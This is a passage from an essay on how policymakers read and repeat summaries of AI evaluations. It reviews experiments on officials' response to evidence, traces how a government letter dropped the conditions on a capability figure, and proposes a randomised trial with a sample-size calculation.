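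Officials may have good reasons for an elasticity below 1, such as a limited budget or the political value of launching something new. But preferences alone can't explain why simple layout changes had such large effects. Officials also felt more certain of their valuations with either aid.

Both formats would suit AI evaluations. A report can compare a new model with its predecessor or a human expert on the same tasks, and convert a score into a unit that matters for the decision, as AISI did when it expressed open models' lag as the months defenders have to prepare. But both formats make readers respond more strongly to the size of a result without telling them how reliable it is. Officials already overrate the quality of evidence behind large effects, so an evaluator who makes an unreliable number more vivid could leave them worse informed. The comparison should therefore include the range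 around the number.

### What is known about AI findings

No published trial appears to have tested whether policymakers understand summaries of AI evaluations. The closest experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), measured attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank. Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the description alone, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. They measured engagement by link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance, so the results don't show whether anyone understood what they read.

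LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) advises people who want to influence AI policy not to underestimate stories. Evaluators should be more careful with them, because a story usually describes one case without saying how often it happens. For example, a vivid account of Claude Mythos Preview taking over AISI's simulated network would be true, but it could leave out that the model failed in seven of its ten attempts.

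Other research on policymakers and AI has mostly addressed different questions. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators about partisanship, and the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covers who aides think should regulate AI. The interviews behind Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards were mostly with people who produce or study evaluations, and Staufer and colleagues list only one of their eight interviewees as working in government. *Regulating AI* (2026), which analysed reports by state AI committees, did no interviews, partly because state officials are hard to recruit.

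Documented uses of AI evaluations show what officials repeat, though not what they understood. The UK government's April 2026 letter to business leaders dropped most of the conditions on AISI's doubling time. The trade body techUK then passed the number on to its members, also without those conditions, in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The letter had said that AISI "assess" the doubling time, but techUK attributed it to "AISI's latest report". A member who looked it up in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published four months earlier, would have found a doubling time of eight months instead of four.

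It is also unclear whether the number changed anything, since the ministers might have given the same basic advice without it. Hjort and colleagues could answer that question for tax letters because they had a comparison group of 937 uninvited mayors, but nobody has one of ministers who never heard about Mythos.

A growing number of officials may read AI summaries instead of the evaluator's own wording. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. A Senate committee staffer told the Washington Examiner about using ChatGPT to summarise agency reports of 40 or 50 pages, and opening the full report only "if something jumps out". Evaluators can easily prepare for this by asking several chatbots to summarise a draft and checking which conditions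 the summaries leave out. If they repeatedly omit a condition such as "with no defenders", it belongs in the same sentence as the score.

### How far do the older experiments carry over?

The finding about reminder letters was still as useful two years after the mayors heard it, but AI findings go out of date much faster. Hjort and colleagues made their follow-up calls 15 to 24 months later. In that time, at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that a leading model can complete would grow 9 to 34 times. Lasting beliefs were a sign of success in Brazil, but an official who still believed a 2024 result about AI in 2026 would be badly misinformed. Spohn and colleagues found that the year of a study, which ranged from 1981 to 2022, had relatively little effect on recommendations. Officials may therefore overlook the date in an AI report unless the text explains what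 has probably changed since.

The measures used in AI evaluations are also less familiar than tax payments. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, people who knew less about a kind of programme generally shifted their views further towards the new result. That suggests a single AI evaluation could sway an official more than a single study of school meals would, so the evaluation's stated limits matter more.

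Officials should trust a developer's test of its own model less than an independent one, but these experiments can't show whether they do. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. A trusted association of municipalities and researchers from well-known universities organised the session for the Brazilian mayors, and Hjort and colleagues warn that officials might respond differently to other sources. The 15 features in Spohn and colleagues' tables did not include the evaluator's identity.

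Vivalt and Coville's participants were too easily impressed by programmes that worked better than expected, but it is not obvious which AI evaluation results count as good news. A high score for hacking could please a minister who wants a strong AI industry and worry one responsible for hospitals' computer systems.

Officials are interested in research and respond strongly to the size of an effect, but much less to the quality of the evidence. This pattern probably carries over to AI evaluations, because studies using different methods have found it in different countries. How much any particular format would help with an AI evaluation is still a guess.

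### A trial that would test it

A good trial would recruit the advisers and legislative staff who write briefs, since they decide which conditions reach a minister. Each would read one of three summaries of the same real evaluation, chosen at random: the evaluator's ordinary executive summary, a short headline conclusion with a range and one limit, or that headline with a side-by-side comparison added. The researchers would also vary whether the summary named the developer or a government institute as the evaluator, and whether the result came from 20 tasks or 1,000.

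Participants would then do four things:

- Answer factual questions, such as whether anyone was defending the network.
- Divide a budget between acting now and testing further.
- Write two sentences for a minister, which markers would check for missing conditions without knowing which version the writer had read.
- Rate how much they liked the summary, so that the researchers could separate preference from understanding.

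The best format would make officials respond more strongly to a result based on 1,000 tasks than to one based on 20. A format that made them more willing to act regardless of the number of tasks would not meet that standard, even if it were popular.

Suppose that 40% of readers of the ordinary summary answered the key factual question correctly, and that the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. With the usual two-sided 5% test, the formula for comparing two groups gives:

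n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

Testing three versions would take about 510 people. At Spohn and colleagues' response rate, reaching that number would mean sending roughly 68,000 emails. Testing whether a format helps officials tell strong evidence from weak would take many more people, although each could read several summaries, as Toma and Bell's participants did. An evaluation institute could also recruit at training events that officials already attend, as in the Brazilian example.

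The researchers should contact everyone again after three months with a result for a newer model, and see who still quotes the old one.
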